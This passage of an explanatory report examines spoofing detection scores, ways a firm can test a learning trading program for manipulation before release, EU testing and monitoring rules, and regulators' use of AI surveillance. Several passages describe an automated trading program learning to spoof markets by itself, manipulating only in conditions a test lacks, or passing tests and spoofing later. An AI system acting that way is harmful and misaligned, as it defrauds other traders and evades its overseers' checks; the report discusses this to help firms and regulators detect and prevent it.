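Fabre and Challet also conclude that spoofers rarely use the best price, and they criticise Cartea and colleagues' model for assuming that spoofers do use it. The scoring rule makes this result almost inevitable, because a genuine sale of $100 is too small to justify any real risk of a fill. With a $10,000 sale, the same calculation would allow a fill probability of up to 22%, and some orders at the best price might well become suspicious. Lee and colleagues' Korean study is better support for the conclusion, because they identified spoofing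 from what each account did next and also found the false orders far from the best price.

A smaller problem is that the paper dates the training data to December 2022 and the results to December 2024. If both dates are right, the network was evaluating orders based on how the market had behaved two years earlier.

The score would be useless as an alarm on its own because it flagged about 670,000 large orders a day, or nearly eight a second. The researchers present it as a first layer of detection. An exchange that knew who owned each order could keep only the flagged orders that the owner cancelled after trading on the other side. It would then be using both the effect of an order and the pattern of trading around it.

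### Testing a program before release

Manipulation requires a market where misleading orders are profitable and a program whose objective rewards that profit. A firm can examine both before anyone is harmed.

For spoofing, the check on the market could start with the fill-probability conditions that Cartea and colleagues derived. All six Nasdaq shares they studied met the two main conditions, so this check would raise a warning for almost any share. The firm would learn from the warning that it can't rely on the market to make spoofing unprofitable, but not which programs are dangerous.

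The program's design says more. Some useful questions are:

- Does its reward include a contract or other holding whose value depends on a price it can move?
- Can it place orders much larger than the amount it wants to trade, and cancel them?
- Did it train in a market that reacted to its orders?

If every answer is yes, the program could profit from manipulation, is able to do it, and has had the experience needed to learn it. It may still not manipulate. To find out, the firm can run the finished program in two simulated markets, one where other traders react to the order book and one where they ignore it. A program with a fixed strategy will place its large orders in both, but if those orders were misleading, its profit should fall sharply in the second. The firm should also run a program that doesn't manipulate in both markets for comparison, because prices change for everyone when traders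 ignore the book.

Unlike searching for patterns, this test doesn't require anyone to guess what the manipulation will look like. But the program might manipulate only in conditions that the simulation lacks, such as an unusually thin order book. A program that keeps learning can also pass the test and start spoofing later.

### What the rules require

An EU regulation known as RTS 6 has required investment firms to test their trading algorithms since January 2018. Before a firm deploys or substantially updates an algorithm, its tests must ensure that the algorithm doesn't behave in unintended ways, follows the trading venue's rules and doesn't contribute to disorderly trading, even in stressed markets. The firm must test the algorithm away from live trading and then release it under preset limits, such as caps on the number and value of its orders. The firm must also be able to cancel all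 its unfilled orders at once in an emergency.

Unplanned spoofing is unintended behaviour, so these duties cover it in principle. But RTS 6 doesn't require the test market to include traders who react to misleading orders, and replayed historical prices don't react. RTS 6 also doesn't define how much a program must learn before it counts as substantially updated.

The same regulation requires each firm to monitor its own orders automatically for signs of manipulation. Alerts must be ready to analyse on the next trading day, and once a year the firm must review how well the system limits false alarms and missed cases. In Frankfurt, Ilex would therefore have had to explain why its monitoring system had raised no alert in March, or why nobody had acted on one.

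The EU's Market Abuse Regulation requires exchanges to look for suspicious orders and report them to the national regulator. An exchange can connect orders from the same account on its own book, but it may not see that the trader profited on another exchange or from a contract tied to the price. Regulators are better placed to find that kind of manipulation because they can combine records from several venues.

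In the United States, the CFTC proposed detailed testing rules for algorithmic traders in 2015. It withdrew them in 2020 and adopted broader principles for exchanges instead.

### AI at the regulators

The CFTC's clearest recent improvement is a conventional surveillance system. Markets Media's *CFTC Enhances Surveillance with Nasdaq Technology* reported in August 2025 that the agency was deploying Nasdaq's market-surveillance platform to replace software from the 1990s.

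The CFTC's use of AI is harder to establish. At a congressional hearing on 16 April (dated in FIA's *CFTC chief defends oversight as Congress presses on insider trading risks*, 2026), Selig promised to find anyone who manipulated the agency's markets. He said the CFTC was using new tools, "from AI to automation and other surveillance systems that we're building out", according to FedScoop's *AI helping downsized CFTC run smoother than ever, chairman claims*. His wording doesn't separate working tools from unfinished ones. The agency's inventory listed only three uses of AI at the time, and when a lawmaker asked for details, Selig first mentioned Microsoft's office software. A committee member said the agency's staff had shrunk by 20% since the end of fiscal 2024, so the CFTC has fewer people to check the new systems' alerts.

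Later statements were about plans. Despite its title, PYMNTS's *CFTC Deploys AI Tools to Modernize Market Surveillance* says that the agency plans to use AI to monitor trading and review registration applications. Law360's *CFTC's Selig Says Agency Is Building AI To Police Markets* also describes work in progress.

EconoTimes' *U.K. Watchdog Weighs AI Assistance for Regulatory Case Reviews* (2026) reported in October that Britain's FCA was considering AI agents to help staff review cases and spot gaps in intelligence, while leaving difficult judgments to people. Paperjam's *L’IA bouscule à son tour les régulateurs financiers européens* reports that senior officials at the EU's markets authority and its anti-money-laundering authority have described ambitions for AI in supervision and obstacles to it.

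*Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision* (Davis, 2026) reported in December that some regulators were using AI to monitor exposures and communication. Monitoring exposures could help reveal a large contract that gives a trader a reason to move a benchmark. Monitoring communication is less likely to catch a program that learned to spoof by itself, because there may be no messages about it. No regulator appears to have published how often its AI tools' spoofing alarms are right.
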